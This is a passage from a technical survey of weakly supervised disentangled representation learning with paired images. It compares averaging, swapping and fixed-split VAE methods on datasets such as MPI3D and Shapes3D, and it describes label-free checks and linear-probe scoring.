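Ada-GVAE beat the best unsupervised method on every dataset, even though picking the best of six after the fact favours the unsupervised methods. It nearly solved the problem on Shapes3D, but the pairs made almost no difference on SmallNORB. On MPI3D, it scored well above the unsupervised methods but still far below 1.

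Other scores mostly agree. One exception is MIG, which measures the gap between the best and second-best latent dimensions for each factor. On MPI3D, Ada-GVAE's median MIG was 0.284, while the unsupervised FactorVAE's was 0.286. On SmallNORB, Ada-GVAE had a lower MIG than Ada-ML-VAE (0.256 against 0.311), although Locatello and colleagues describe it as at least as good.

A β of 1 worked best in most cases, whereas unsupervised β-VAEs usually need a much larger value. This is likely because the pairs already align the latent dimensions with the factors, so a high β only discards information. Locatello and colleagues did not try values below 1.

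Ada-GVAE's scores also fell steadily on every dataset as the number of changed factors, k, rose from 1. When most factors changed, it scored much like an ordinary β-VAE. This makes sense because fewer shared factors leave fewer dimensions to average, and a pair with nothing to average is equivalent to two separate images. More changed factors also make the threshold more likely to miss one.

#### When the experimenter knows what changed

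Knowing which factor changed generally helped if the information was complete. With k = 1 and the changed factor known, GVAE did better than Ada-GVAE on MPI3D. Locatello and colleagues then let a random number of factors change but identified only one of them to GVAE. Its disentanglement got worse, most of all on the datasets with more factors (dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D), and so did ML-VAE's.

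GVAE treats everything not on the list of changes as shared. If the list mentions the base joint but the camera moved as well, GVAE averages the camera height of two images taken from different heights, and the decoder gets the wrong height for both. Ada-GVAE would probably have detected the difference. A log of robot commands is therefore safe to use as group information only if nothing outside the log can change. Otherwise, the adaptive method is the better choice. Locatello and colleagues suggest that combining the two methods might work even better when the changes are only partly known.

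### Choosing a model without labels

In unsupervised training, no measure computed without labels could identify the good runs. In the 2020 study, Locatello and colleagues chose among weakly supervised models by their reconstruction loss on pairs, which measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the two images after the averaging. Unlike an ordinary reconstruction loss, this one increases when a dimension mixes a shared factor with a changed one, because averaging that dimension distorts both reconstructions.

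Both the loss and the full objective correlated consistently with the disentanglement scores. Models chosen by these measures were competitive with unsupervised models chosen using labels, which is a demanding comparison because someone without labels could not choose models that way.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether a low loss predicts usefulness, training over a million classifiers on the frozen representations:

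- Classifiers that predicted the factors from 10 to 10,000 labelled examples were generally more accurate when the loss was lower.
- The same held when the training and test sets differed, for example when all the training objects were red and none of the test objects were. Accuracy was lower than in the ordinary test but well above guessing.
- The loss tracked unfairness, meaning how far a classifier's predictions depend on a sensitive factor that has nothing to do with its target, as closely as the disentanglement scores did.
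- On visual puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices, models with a lower loss led to better performance, but only when the puzzle-solving network had few training examples.

These correlations have at least two possible sources besides disentanglement. A lower β improves reconstruction almost automatically, and β = 1 also gave the best disentanglement here, so some of the correlation may come from differences in β. The loss might therefore be less useful for choosing between seeds when β is fixed at 1. A lower loss also means that the latent vector contains more information about the image, which helps a classifier whether or not the factors are in separate dimensions.

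### Swapping instead of averaging

If two images share a factor, exchanging their encodings of it should not change either reconstruction. *SW-VAE* (Zhu, Xie and Abd-Almageed, 2022) bases its training method on this. It encodes both images, computes the same KL gaps as Ada-GVAE, and treats the k dimensions with the largest gaps as changed. It then exchanges the remaining dimensions between the two latent vectors, decodes the results, and penalizes any difference between the reconstructions before and after the exchange. The penalty comes from either a pixel-by-pixel comparison or a second network trained to tell the two reconstructions apart.

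Early in training the gaps are unreliable, so exchanging many dimensions can do harm. Zhu and colleagues therefore exchange one dimension at first and gradually increase the number. They also start with pairs that differ in a single factor and gradually increase the number of differing factors. Much of the method's performance comes from these two increases. On dSprites, DCI was 0.347 with neither, 0.610 with only the increase in differing factors, and 0.685 with both.

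SW-VAE, which has been compared with Ada-GVAE on MPI3D toy, has two forms. One is given only the maximum number of changed factors, and the other is given the exact number.

| Method | DCI | MIG | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada-ML-VAE | 0.392 | 0.293 | 0.093 |
| Ada-GVAE | 0.427 | 0.347 | 0.238 |
| SW-VAE, maximum k known | 0.452 | 0.394 | 0.210 |
| SW-VAE, exact k known | 0.554 | 0.467 | 0.213 |

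When only the maximum number of differing factors is known, SW-VAE scores barely higher than Ada-GVAE on DCI and slightly lower on SAP, which, like MIG, compares the best latent dimension for each factor with the second best. When the exact number is known, SW-VAE has a clear lead on DCI and MIG. On Shapes3D, however, Ada-GVAE had the higher DCI, at 0.946 against 0.920 for the better version of SW-VAE.

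Ada-GVAE's threshold does not require the number of changed factors, k, and Locatello and colleagues used this threshold in all their adaptive models. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless describe Ada-GVAE as requiring the exact number, and present their own method, SW-VAE, as needing less supervision. SW-VAE does need some information about k, which may explain part of its lead, so the table is not a pure comparison of swapping and averaging.

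A third option is to control which latent dimensions pass gradients to the encoder. *Gated Variational Autoencoders* (Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden, 2019) introduces the Gated-VAE, in which the encoder receives one image and the decoder has to produce its partner. The decoder uses the whole latent vector, but the error changes the encoder only through the block assigned to the factors that the two images share. That block can therefore learn only information in the first image that helps predict the second. On dSprites, gating improved average disentanglement over ten runs for each of three kinds of VAE. Like GVAE, it requires knowing which factors each pair shares.

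### Objections to averaging

Tran, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly-Supervised Group Disentanglement using Total Correlation*, found two weaknesses in GVAE and ML-VAE. They divided the Shapes3D factors into an object group (colour, size and type) and a background group (floor colour, wall colour and viewing angle), and gave each group five of the ten latent dimensions. In one trained GVAE, object colour ended up in the background block, where one dimension had a mutual information of 0.76 with it, while no dimension of the object block had more than 0.05. The object block held a little information about object type and very little else. The model's MIG was still a respectable 0.55, because MIG is computed from single dimensions, regardless of their block.

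Averaging constrains only the block it is applied to. A method that always averages the object block and never the background block keeps changed factors out of the object block, but it doesn't keep shared factors out of the background block. Ada-GVAE has less of this problem when the shared factors vary from pair to pair, because it averages a given dimension in some pairs and not in others.

The second weakness is that small groups can hurt performance. On dSprites, Tran and colleagues found that GVAE and ML-VAE scored lower and less consistently when few images shared the same factors, and many datasets have only two images per group.

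Their remedy adds a penalty on the total correlation between the two blocks and replaces averaging with a KL penalty that pulls the two images' shared blocks together. These changes nearly doubled the average and best scores of GVAE and ML-VAE on dSprites and raised them by at least 10% on Shapes3D.

The total correlation penalty probably does not prevent the collapse by itself. A block that contains no information is independent of everything, so an empty object block fully satisfies the penalty. The ordinary KL term also already penalises dependence between blocks, as part of the total correlation over all dimensions, so the new term mainly increases the weight on that dependence. Simon and colleagues make a related argument about single images, that low total correlation is not enough to explain why VAEs disentangle. Using some pairs that share the object and others that share the background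 does rule out an empty block, because when the background block has to match across two images with different objects, the object information has to be stored elsewhere.

A follow-up by Tran, Khasahmadi and colleagues (2021), *Group-Disentangled Representation Learning with Weakly-Supervised Regularization*, supports this reading. Their model, GroupVAE, drops the total correlation term and keeps the KL penalty, and they chose at random for each pair which group the images would share. They report that training only on pairs with the same shared group can make that group's block constant, and that alternating the shared group overcomes this. They scored the model with group-MIG, a variant of MIG that measures only how well each group is stored in its own block. GroupVAE scored 0.54 on dSprites, compared with 0.11 for ML-VAE and 0.14 for GVAE, and 0.60 on Shapes3D, compared with 0.47 and 0.45.

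Ada-GVAE still separated individual factors better than GroupVAE on Shapes3D, with a MIG of 0.56 against 0.31. On dSprites the two were level, at 0.26 and 0.27. GroupVAE does not try to separate factors within a group, so its lower score on Shapes3D is expected.

### Ada-GVAE against newer methods

Ada-GVAE has become a standard baseline, and work from late 2024 onwards gives mixed evidence on how well it holds up. Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024), in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, compared it with an autoencoder that spreads every factor across the whole latent vector and recovers each one with a fixed linear operation. Their model is given the identity of the factor that changed in each pair, so they modified Ada-GVAE to make its supervision more comparable. They trained each model with five seeds.

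Zhang and colleagues compared it in 2026 with AdaSSL, a contrastive method with an extra latent variable that describes how the two images differ. They used 3DIdent, a dataset of realistic renderings of a teapot that vary in ten factors, with pairs that differ in a few randomly chosen factors.

| Dataset | Comparison | Ada-GVAE (DCI) | Best other method (DCI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | Sun and colleagues | 0.664 | 0.863 |
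| Shapes3D | Sun and colleagues | 0.963 | 0.926 |
| MPI3D | Sun and colleagues | 0.343 | 0.828 |
| 3DIdent | Zhang and colleagues | 0.458 | 0.466 |

In late 2024, Ada-GVAE was still ahead on Shapes3D but far behind on MPI3D, where the gap is too large for random seeds to explain. The two scores do not measure quite the same thing, because Sun and colleagues first convert their model's output into an explicit, quantised form with a separate vector for each factor, while Ada-GVAE has to put each factor in a single number. Someone who needs one interpretable coordinate per factor therefore gains less from the newer model than the scores suggest.

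Their results also disagree with the 2020 study on two points. GVAE, which was given the changed factors, scored lower than the modified Ada-GVAE on all three datasets (0.245 against 0.343 on MPI3D), whereas in the 2020 study this information generally helped when k = 1. Shu and colleagues' model had a DCI of only 0.033 on MPI3D. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained to produce samples that a second network can't distinguish from real data. Locatello and colleagues had found that such models did especially well on MPI3D. Differences in implementation probably explain some of these disagreements, so small gaps between baselines from different papers mean little.

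On MPI3D toy, *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports a DCI of 0.710 for a model that learns to turn noise gradually into images, and 0.300 for the strongest VAE in the comparison. Ada-GVAE scored 0.427 on the same images in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which is higher than that VAE but lower than the new model, as far as scores from separate experiments can be compared.

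In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, averaging across pairs made the latent dimensions line up better with the factors without adding information about them. With β = 1, Ada-GVAE had a DCI of 0.410, about twice the 0.208 of a β-VAE trained on single images. Raising β to 100 increased Ada-GVAE's score to 0.458, so β = 1 is not always best. But a linear regression recovered the factors no better from Ada-GVAE (R² between 0.62 and 0.65) than from the β-VAE (about 0.67). AdaSSL's best-aligned version matched Ada-GVAE on DCI within the variation between seeds and reached an R² of 0.886. Another version reached an R² of 0.933, but its DCI was only 0.276.

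## Training when the same factors are always shared

If every pair shares the same factors, the experimenter can assign some latent dimensions to those factors before training and keep the assignment fixed, with no need to estimate which dimensions to match. For example, if the two MPI3D toy images in each pair always have the same camera height and background colour, while the object and joint angles vary freely, the shared block should hold camera height and background colour, and each image should have its own independent block for the other factors.

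A fixed split also allows a separate encoder and decoder for each view, so the views can be as different as an image and a caption. Encoder 1 turns the first view x₁ into a distribution over the shared block c and another over its independent block w₁. Encoder 2 does the same for x₂, producing distributions over c and w₂. Decoder 1 rebuilds x₁ from c and w₁, and decoder 2 rebuilds x₂ from c and w₂.

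Both encoders estimate c, so the model needs a rule for combining the estimates. ML-VAE multiplies the two densities, which is known as a product of experts. Many models with a fixed split instead use a mixture of experts, picking one encoder at random and drawing c from it alone. Märtens and Yau (2024) explain in *Disentangling shared and private latent factors in multimodal Variational Autoencoders* that when c comes from view 1, decoder 2 has to rebuild view 2 from information in view 1, so training pushes the encoders to put shared factors in c. The usual product-of-experts objective has no such cross-view task, and in their experiments it found the shared factors less reliably.

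### The common information VAE

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, based a fixed split on the Gács–Körner common information of two views. This is the largest entropy of any variable that can be computed exactly from either view alone.

Common information differs from mutual information, which also counts correlations that neither view determines exactly. Suppose two sensors record the same bit plus a little noise, and the two noises have a correlation of 0.99. Either sensor determines the bit, so the common information is 1 bit. The mutual information is about 3.8 bits, because each sensor's noise also helps to predict the other's. As the correlation approaches 1, the mutual information grows without limit. The shared factors of an image pair are like the bit, since each image determines them.

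Training minimises this loss, averaged over pairs:

Loss = − E[log p(x₁|c, w₁)] − E[log p(x₂|c, w₂)]
 + λ · KL(q(c|x₁) ‖ q(c|x₂))
 + β_c · [KL(q(c|x₁) ‖ p(c)) + KL(q(c|x₂) ‖ p(c))]
 + β_w · [KL(q(w₁|x₁) ‖ p(w₁)) + KL(q(w₂|x₂) ‖ p(w₂))]

The first line is the reconstruction loss for both views. The term with weight λ penalises differences between the two encoders' outputs for the shared block. If it reaches zero, either view alone gives the same c, which is the condition in the definition of common information. The last two lines are the usual KL penalties on information, with one weight for the shared block and another for the independent blocks.

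The weight β_w has to be higher than β_c because an independent block can hold anything that the shared block can. A factor that the model stores with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds a penalty of about 2.3 nats per view before weighting. Kleinman and colleagues used β_c = 0.1, β_w = 10 and λ = 0.1. With these values, the penalty for keeping a shared factor in the shared block is 0.1 × 2.3 × 2 = 0.46, while the penalty for keeping a copy in each independent block is 46. If the weights were equal, the two penalties would be the same, and any slight disagreement between the encoders would favour the independent blocks.

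These penalties don't keep independent factors out of the shared block. Suppose the model stores the base-joint angle there, with each encoder encoding its own image's angle. The KL divergence between the two encodings averages about 99 nats, which λ reduces to 9.9. Adding the 0.46 gives a total penalty of roughly 10, compared with 46 for using the independent blocks as intended. Random sampling prevents this, because the model takes c from one of the two encoders at random. If c contained the joint angle, one of the two images would be reconstructed with the other's angle.

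In most of the experiments, each decoder received all the blocks, including the other view's independent block. Restricting each decoder to its own view's blocks also separated the factors.

### What the recovery theorem covers

Kleinman and colleagues prove that their objective recovers the common information under these conditions:

- The two encoders agree exactly on the shared block, so that the λ term is zero.
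- The encoders and decoders can represent any function, and training finds the best solution.
- β_c = 0 and β_w is less than 1.
- Each decoder uses only the shared block and its own view's independent block.

The shared block then holds the variable that maximizes common information, and each independent block holds the remaining information about its view. By a companion result, this variable equals the shared factors, up to an invertible change of coordinates, if the shared factors and each view's independent factors are all statistically independent of one another and each view determines its factors. As with any fixed pairing, the guarantee applies to the block as a whole, not to the individual factors within it.

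The proof compares how storing information in each block changes the total loss. With perfect decoders, each nat of information about a view reduces the reconstruction loss by one nat. Storing it in the shared block adds no penalty, because β_c = 0, so the model stores everything there that the two encoders can agree on. Storing it in an independent block adds a penalty of β_w, which is less than one nat, so the model also stores whatever the shared block can't. A second copy of a shared factor would add the same penalty per nat without reducing the reconstruction loss. Leaving a shared factor out of the shared block therefore always raises the total loss, because the model must either store the factor in an independent block at a penalty or reconstruct the view less well.

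The experiments used β_w = 10, which is outside the theorem's range. The independent blocks still encoded information, and the split on Shapes3D was close to clean. By the same accounting, the blocks should have stayed empty, because each nat in them would add ten times as much to the loss as it removed. They probably filled because the decoder scores each pixel separately. Moving an object changes hundreds of pixels, so one nat about its position can reduce the reconstruction loss by far more than one nat. The right value of β_w therefore depends on image size and decoder type, and a value that works on one dataset may fail on another.

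### When the independent blocks carry everything

An independent block is computed from its own view, so it can hold everything about that view. If it does, the decoder can reconstruct the view just as well without the shared block. This failure is known as the shortcut.

Larger independent blocks make the shortcut easier. In *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017) trained a non-variational autoencoder by swapping the shared blocks of each pair. The decoder had to rebuild x₁ from w₁ and the shared block of x₂, and x₂ from w₂ and the shared block of x₁. They found that this constraint can fail when the blocks have too many dimensions, because an independent block with room for the whole image lets the decoder satisfy it perfectly without using the shared block.

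Their remedy uses a third, unrelated image x₃. The decoder generates an image from the independent block of x₃ and the shared block of x₁, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real pairs from pairs made of x₁ and this generated image. If the independent block held all the information, the generated image would be x₃. Its camera height would usually differ from that of x₁, so the discriminator could detect the false pair. To fool the discriminator, the decoder has to take the camera height from the shared block.

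Palumbo, Daunhawer and Vogt (2023), in *MMVAE+*, prevent the shortcut without a discriminator, by making the model rebuild one view from the other. With two views, a training step goes like this:

1. Draw c from view 1's encoder.
2. Rebuild view 1 from c and w₁, with w₁ drawn from view 1's encoder.
3. Rebuild view 2 from c and a random vector in place of w₂. The random vector comes from an auxiliary distribution that does not depend on the image.
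4. Do the same with the roles of the views reversed, and average the two results.

In step 3 the decoder gets information about view 2 only from c. If c carries no information, the reconstruction is no better than a guess. *A tutorial on multi-view autoencoders using the multi-view-AE library* (2024) gives the objective for any number of views, in which each independent block is used only to reconstruct its own view.

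Reconstruction across views encourages the model to encode the shared factors in the shared block, but only the KL penalty discourages it from also copying them into the independent blocks. Zhang, Shen and Wang (2025), in *Disentanglement of Variations with Multi-modal Generative Modeling*, note that the results of MMVAE+ depend somewhat on the relative sizes of the blocks.

A higher β_w makes spare dimensions less harmful. Kleinman and colleagues gave their model five dimensions per block for three shared and three independent factors, and it still separated the shared factors from the independent ones at β_w = 100. Someone who doesn't know the number of factors could start with large blocks and raise β_w until the reconstructions begin to lose detail.

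### When independent factors enter the shared block

Useful information improves reconstruction wherever the model stores it. If independent factors account for most of a view, using the shared block for them can improve reconstruction more than using it for a faint shared signal.

Märtens and Yau tested this with two tables of simulated measurements, each with ten columns that depended on shared factors. They increased the number of columns that depended only on one table's independent factors, up to 1,000 in the first table. As they did, the established models rapidly became worse at predicting one table's shared columns from the other table, even with blocks of the right size.

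To fix this, they restrict which errors can update the shared part of the encoder. When the model reconstructs a view from that view's own encoding, the decoder still uses the shared block, but the reconstruction error does not update that part of the encoder. Only errors from reconstructing the other view do, so the shared block can learn only what helps to predict the other view.

This made the model more robust but did not fully solve the problem. In data from 479 breast cancer patients, one view was the activity of 1,500 genes and the other was 26,000 measurements of chemical marks on DNA. The modified model predicted genes related to the oestrogen receptor with a median R² of 0.26, compared with 0.04 for the next best model. In a smaller study of 126 leukaemia patients, the test was whether a linear classifier on the shared block could detect a known mutation. With 500 unrelated genes,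 the modified model had an AUC of 0.84 and the best alternative had 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. With 1,000 unrelated genes, the modified model's AUC dropped to 0.62.

Koukuntla, Kaminsky and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised discovery of the shared and private geometry in multi-view data*, use a stricter version called a crossed autoencoder, which always rebuilds each view using the shared block encoded from the other view. The shared block from view 2 cannot contain view 1's independent factors, because view 2 has no information about them. It could still contain view 2's own independent factors, because the loss doesn't penalise them even though they don't help to rebuild view 1. Their model has no KL penalty on the shared block, and adding a small one would discourage this.

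### Statistically independent blocks can hold the wrong factors

Several methods try to separate the blocks by making them statistically independent. Some use a total correlation penalty, and others train a network to detect any relationship between the blocks while training the encoders to make it undetectable. Koukuntla and colleagues argue that making the blocks independent cannot guarantee the right split.

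Suppose the shared block holds the camera height and background colour but also the base-joint angle, which belongs in the independent block with the remaining factors. All seven MPI3D factors are statistically independent, so the two blocks are too, and a network that looks for dependence between them will find none. The same is true if the camera height is in the independent block instead of the shared one.

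Comparing one view's independent block with the other view itself does reveal a missing shared factor. For example, w₁ helps to predict x₂ if it contains the camera height, but not if it contains only independent factors. Koukuntla and colleagues' model, SPLICE, therefore has two extra "measurement networks", one that predicts x₂ from w₁ and one that predicts x₁ from w₂. When w₁ is uninformative about x₂, the best prediction is the average of all second views, which is the same for every input. The encoders therefore learn to make the measurement networks' outputs vary as little as possible, while the measurement networks keep learning to predict better. The measurement networks get five updates for every update of the encoders, and the procedure occasionally restarts them from scratch so that they don't get stuck.

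A constant prediction shows only that w₁ doesn't affect the average of x₂, and w₁ could still affect the spread. For instance, if w₁ revealed whether a pixel in x₂ was always grey or was black and white equally often, the average would be grey in both cases and the network's output would not change. Koukuntla and colleagues call the weaker condition, that the average doesn't depend on w₁, first-order independence. In their experiments, it seemed to be enough to produce full statistical independence.

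The crossed autoencoder keeps independent factors out of the shared block, while the measurement networks keep shared factors out of the independent blocks. On pairs of handwritten digits, where the second image was a randomly rotated copy of the first, the shared block encoded which digit it was and the independent block encoded the angle of rotation. A second round of training made distances in the latent space match distances along the surface formed by the images, which placed the angles along a one-dimensional curve.

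### The reference ambiguity

A model can put every factor in the right block and still encode the independent factors differently depending on the shared ones, as in the camera-dependent rotation described earlier. Szabó and colleagues call this the reference ambiguity and prove that training on pairs that always share the same factors cannot rule it out, even with unlimited data.

Their example has two types of car, seen from any angle between −180 and 180 degrees with equal probability. The two images in a pair show the same type of car from different angles. An encoder could store the angle in the independent block, unchanged for the first type and with its sign reversed for the second. The stored angles have the same distribution for both types, so the independent block carries no information about the type. The decoder uses the type in the shared block to undo the reversal, so its reconstructions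 are perfect. But if someone takes the stored angle of a first-type car at 30 degrees and decodes it with the shared block of a second-type car, the result is a second-type car at −30 degrees.

The camera-dependent rotation needed at least two independent factors, but if the shared factor is discrete, the encoding of a single independent factor can also depend on it. For example, a model trained on MPI3D could store the base-joint angle forwards for two camera heights and backwards for the third. If the shared factor is continuous, a smooth encoder can't jump from forwards to backwards, so a single independent factor that varies along a line is safe. The encoding of an angle that covers a full circle can still depend on the shared factor, because its zero point can shift gradually as that factor changes.

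The general proof requires only two equally likely values of the independent factor. The encoder swaps them for half of the shared values and leaves them unchanged for the other half. The map printed in the paper sends both values to the same code, so no decoder could tell them apart, but using the swap instead fixes the proof.

The other remedies in this section don't help with the ambiguity. In the common information VAE, the loss for an independent block w of a view x amounts to maximising

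(1 − β_w) · I(x; w | c) − β_w · I(w; c)

where I is mutual information and the first term counts only what w adds to c. The best solution has I(w; c) = 0, and the mirrored code satisfies that as well as the true angle does. SPLICE's measurement networks also find nothing, since the mirrored angle of one image reveals nothing about the other.

As with the camera-dependent rotation, the solution is to add pairs that keep the independent factors the same while the shared ones change. Such pairs may not exist when the views come from different instruments. Without them, a model relies on the inductive biases of its networks. These are often enough. Szabó and colleagues saw no ambiguity on several synthetic datasets, and found that whether it appears depends on how complex the data are.

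### Recent models

#### Hölder++

*Hölder++* (Vo, Martínez-García and Valera, 2026) changes two parts of MMVAE+. The first is how the model combines the encoders' estimates of the shared block, c. MMVAE+ draws c from one encoder at a time, and Hölder++ sometimes draws it from a Gaussian that combines two encoders instead. The weight on this Gaussian rises with the overlap between the two encoders' distributions. With two views, it is 0 when the distributions don't overlap, so c is drawn as in MMVAE+, and ½ when they are identical.

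In the second change, the model infers the shared block first and passes it to the independent block's encoder, so that this encoder can mainly encode the remaining information. Vo and colleagues call the model Hölder+ without this change and Hölder++ with it.

The models were tested on pairs of a handwritten digit (from MNIST) and a photographed house number (from SVHN) showing the same digit. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that identifies the digit from each block of the handwritten image's latent code, where chance is about 0.10. DCMEM is a model trained with a contrastive loss, which works only with two views.

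| Model | Digit from the shared block | Digit from the independent block |
|---|---|---|
| MMVAE+ | 0.857 | 0.471 |
| Hölder+ | 0.966 | 0.479 |
| Hölder++ | 0.970 | 0.387 |
| DCMEM | 0.989 | 0.241 |

The new way of combining encoders improved the shared block, and inferring the shared block first reduced the leakage. But the digit could still be predicted from the independent block of Hölder++ almost four times as often as chance, and DCMEM did better on both measures. On the photographed digits, predictions from the independent block were close to chance for all the models.

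A test on photographs of birds with captions shows the effect of the second change more clearly. Vo and colleagues held the shared block fixed, varied the independent block, and measured how consistently the decoded images showed the same category of bird. Hölder+ scored 0.442, MMVAE+ scored 0.846, and Hölder++ scored 0.870. When they added the second change to MMVAE+ alone, its score rose to 0.960. The low score of Hölder+ may come from its combined Gaussian. With two views, the model uses both real independent blocks whenever it draws c from that Gaussian, so those training steps contain no cross-view reconstruction and do not prevent the shortcut.

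Combining the encoders did improve image quality. When generating faces from a mask and a list of attributes, Hölder+ had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 78.8, Hölder++ 80.7 and MMVAE+ 98.3. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

#### IDMVAE

Zhang, Shen and Wang's model, IDMVAE, keeps the MMVAE+ objective and adds two losses and a more flexible prior. The first is a contrastive loss on the shared blocks. The second loss, generative augmentation, uses images that the model makes itself:

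1. Encode two unrelated images, x and x′, from the same kind of view.
2. Decode the shared block of x together with the independent block of x′.
3. Encode the resulting image again.
4. Penalise the model if the new shared block differs from that of x, or the new independent block from that of x′.

The prior for the latent blocks is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic latent vectors step by step. Unlike a single Gaussian, it can represent separate clusters, such as one for each digit.

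The main test used sets of five images that show the same digit on different backgrounds, with the digit in a random quadrant of each image. The digit is the shared factor, and the quadrant is an independent one. The results below are from linear classifiers that predicted both factors from each block. Chance accuracy is 0.10 for the digit and 0.25 for the quadrant.

| Model | Digit from shared | Quadrant from shared | Quadrant from independent | Digit from independent |
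|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVAE+ | 0.382 | 0.355 | 0.999 | 0.341 |
| IDMVAE | 0.983 | 0.271 | 0.999 | 0.162 |
| IDMVAE without the contrastive loss | 0.111 | 0.267 | 0.999 | 0.356 |
| IDMVAE without augmentation | 0.977 | 0.277 | 0.999 | 0.202 |
| IDMVAE with the diffusion prior | 0.982 | 0.267 | 0.999 | 0.143 |

The contrastive loss accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, the shared block lost the digit entirely. Zhang, Shen and Wang explain that the digit covers few pixels, so a model that learns only from reconstruction can ignore it. Augmentation reduced leakage by a smaller amount. The diffusion prior helped most in generating new sets from scratch, where it raised the share of sets with the same digit in all five images from 7% to 66%.

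In captioned photographs of birds, the category of bird is the shared factor, and the direction it faces appears only in the photograph. IDMVAE's shared block predicted direction at chance (0.501) and category with an accuracy of 0.815. For MMVAE+, the accuracies were 0.692 for direction and 0.725 for category. Adding the diffusion prior to IDMVAE had mixed effects, raising category accuracy to 0.840 from the shared block but also from 0.200 to 0.321 from the independent block. Generative augmentation doesn't resolve the reference ambiguity, because when the model decodes a mirrored angle and encodes the result, it gets the same mirrored angle back.

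#### DISCoVeR

*Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues, 2026) is the conference paper on DisCoVR, which was spelled DISCoVeR in the 2025 version. The method needs no pairs, but each observation has a label for the condition it came from, such as treated or untreated. The model learns a shared block that doesn't depend on the condition and a second block that does. "Shared" has a broader meaning here than in the rest of this section. If the label were the background colour of MPI3D, the shared block would hold the other six factors, including the joint angles.

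The model decodes each observation twice, once from the shared block alone and once from both blocks. The first reconstruction can't use the condition-specific block, so the shared block has to be informative. A classifier learns to predict the condition from this first reconstruction, and the encoder learns to make the classifier fail. The prior for the condition-specific block is a Gaussian centred on the average shared block for that condition, which also encourages the encoder to keep the shared block informative.

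Slavutsky and colleagues tested DisCoVR on a problem with a known answer, in which the observation is the sum of two standard normal variables and the label indicates whether the second is positive. The KL divergence between the model's distribution for the first variable and the correct one was 0.17, compared with 1.77 for the best competing model. On points along a noisy spiral, one competitor had the lowest mutual information between its blocks (0.002, against 0.005 for DisCoVR). But a classifier trained on that competitor's reconstructions was 30 percentage points from the best achievable accuracy, compared with 1.1 for DisCoVR. Low mutual information between blocks is therefore poor evidence of a good split unless one also checks what the blocks contain.

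The classifier that enforces the split is usually simple, often a logistic regression, and its only input is the reconstruction. The shared block could still contain condition information that such a classifier can't use.

### Two checks that need no labels

Most of the scores above require the true factors. Two checks need only held-out pairs.

#### Swapping the shared blocks

If the encoded images of a pair exchange their shared blocks before decoding, the decoder should still reconstruct each original image, as in SW-VAE. If the error is clearly higher than for an ordinary reconstruction, the shared block contains something that differs between the images, and the decoder uses it. In the MPI3D example, if the arm moves towards its position in the other image, a joint angle has entered the shared block.

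A model that ignores its shared block also passes this test, so the test needs a second part that replaces the shared block with one from an unrelated image and decodes again. The camera height and background should change to match the unrelated image, and the error should rise sharply. If it doesn't, the model is ignoring its shared block.

IDMVAE's evaluation used trained classifiers to read the digits in generated images. When MMVAE+ kept an image's shared block and drew a random independent block, it preserved the digit only 12% of the time. When it kept the independent block and drew a random shared block, it preserved the digit 92% of the time. The second result shows that the independent block was carrying the digit despite the cross-view training. IDMVAE preserved the digit 90% of the time in the first test and 16% in the second.

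#### Predicting one view from the other

One test of the shared block is to encode the first view, keep only its shared block, and decode that as the second view with a random independent block. R² then measures how well the result matches the real second view, and always predicting the average image scores 0. A score near 0 means that the shared block is empty or that the decoder ignores it. The score can't reach 1, because the first view contains no information about the second view's independent factors. Märtens and Yau calculated R² separately for each measured feature, which is better than one overall figure. With images, a large background can produce a high average even if the model has lost a shared factor that affects only a few pixels.

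One way to test the split is to train a new network to predict view 2 from the independent block of view 1. If the split is clean, the network should do no better than predicting the average image. A better prediction suggests that shared factors have leaked into the independent block, although, as with probes, correlated factors can produce the same result even when the split is perfect. SPLICE's measurement networks use this idea, and the test works for any model with a fixed split.

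The table shows which failures each check can detect.

| Failure | Swap within a pair | Shared block from an unrelated image | Predict view 2 from the shared block | Predict view 2 from the independent block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent block carries everything | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared factors in both blocks | No | Only if the decoder ignores the shared copy | No | Yes |
| Independent factor in the shared block | Yes | No | No | No |
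| Reference ambiguity | No | Only by looking at the images | No | No |

Decoding one independent block with the shared blocks of a few dozen unrelated images, then comparing the results side by side, can reveal the reference ambiguity. The arm should hold the same pose in all of them. If the pose is mirrored whenever the camera is high, the independent block has a different meaning at that height.

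## Scoring the split with linear probes on latent blocks

If some images have factor labels, an experimenter can test directly what each block contains. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that learns to predict one factor from the latent vectors of a trained model, whose weights stay fixed. If a probe predicts camera height well from the shared block but no better than guessing from the independent block, the model probably encodes camera height in the shared block, as the experimenter intended.

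### The procedure

1. Freeze the encoder, run it on every labelled image and save the latent vectors.

2. Fix the blocks before looking at any labels. For a model with a fixed split, the training set-up already determines which dimensions belong to which block. An experimenter who instead assigns each dimension to the block whose factors it predicts best, and then scores those blocks on the same labels, will find a good split even in a poor model.

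3. Divide the labelled images into a training set and a test set. Kleinman and colleagues used 8,000 and 2,000 images. If the labelled images come in pairs, put both members of a pair in the same set, because their shared latents are nearly identical and a flexible probe could score well by memorising them.

4. Train one probe for each factor on each block. MPI3D has seven factors, so two blocks need 14 probes.

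5. Score every probe on the test images, correct the score for chance, and enter it in a table with one row per factor and one column per block.

6. Repeat this for several models trained with different random seeds, and report the spread.

Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues (2026) give an easily copied recipe for step 4 in *Aligned, yet distinct*. They rescale each latent dimension to mean 0 and variance 1, using only training-set statistics, then fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights (C = 1 in the usual software) for at most 1,000 iterations.

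Step 5 corrects for chance because guessing gets the object's size right half the time but its colour only one time in six. Chance-corrected accuracy is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), so a score of 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If some values of a factor are more common than others, balanced accuracy is safer. It averages the accuracy for each value, so a probe can't beat chance by always predicting the most common one.

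### A worked table

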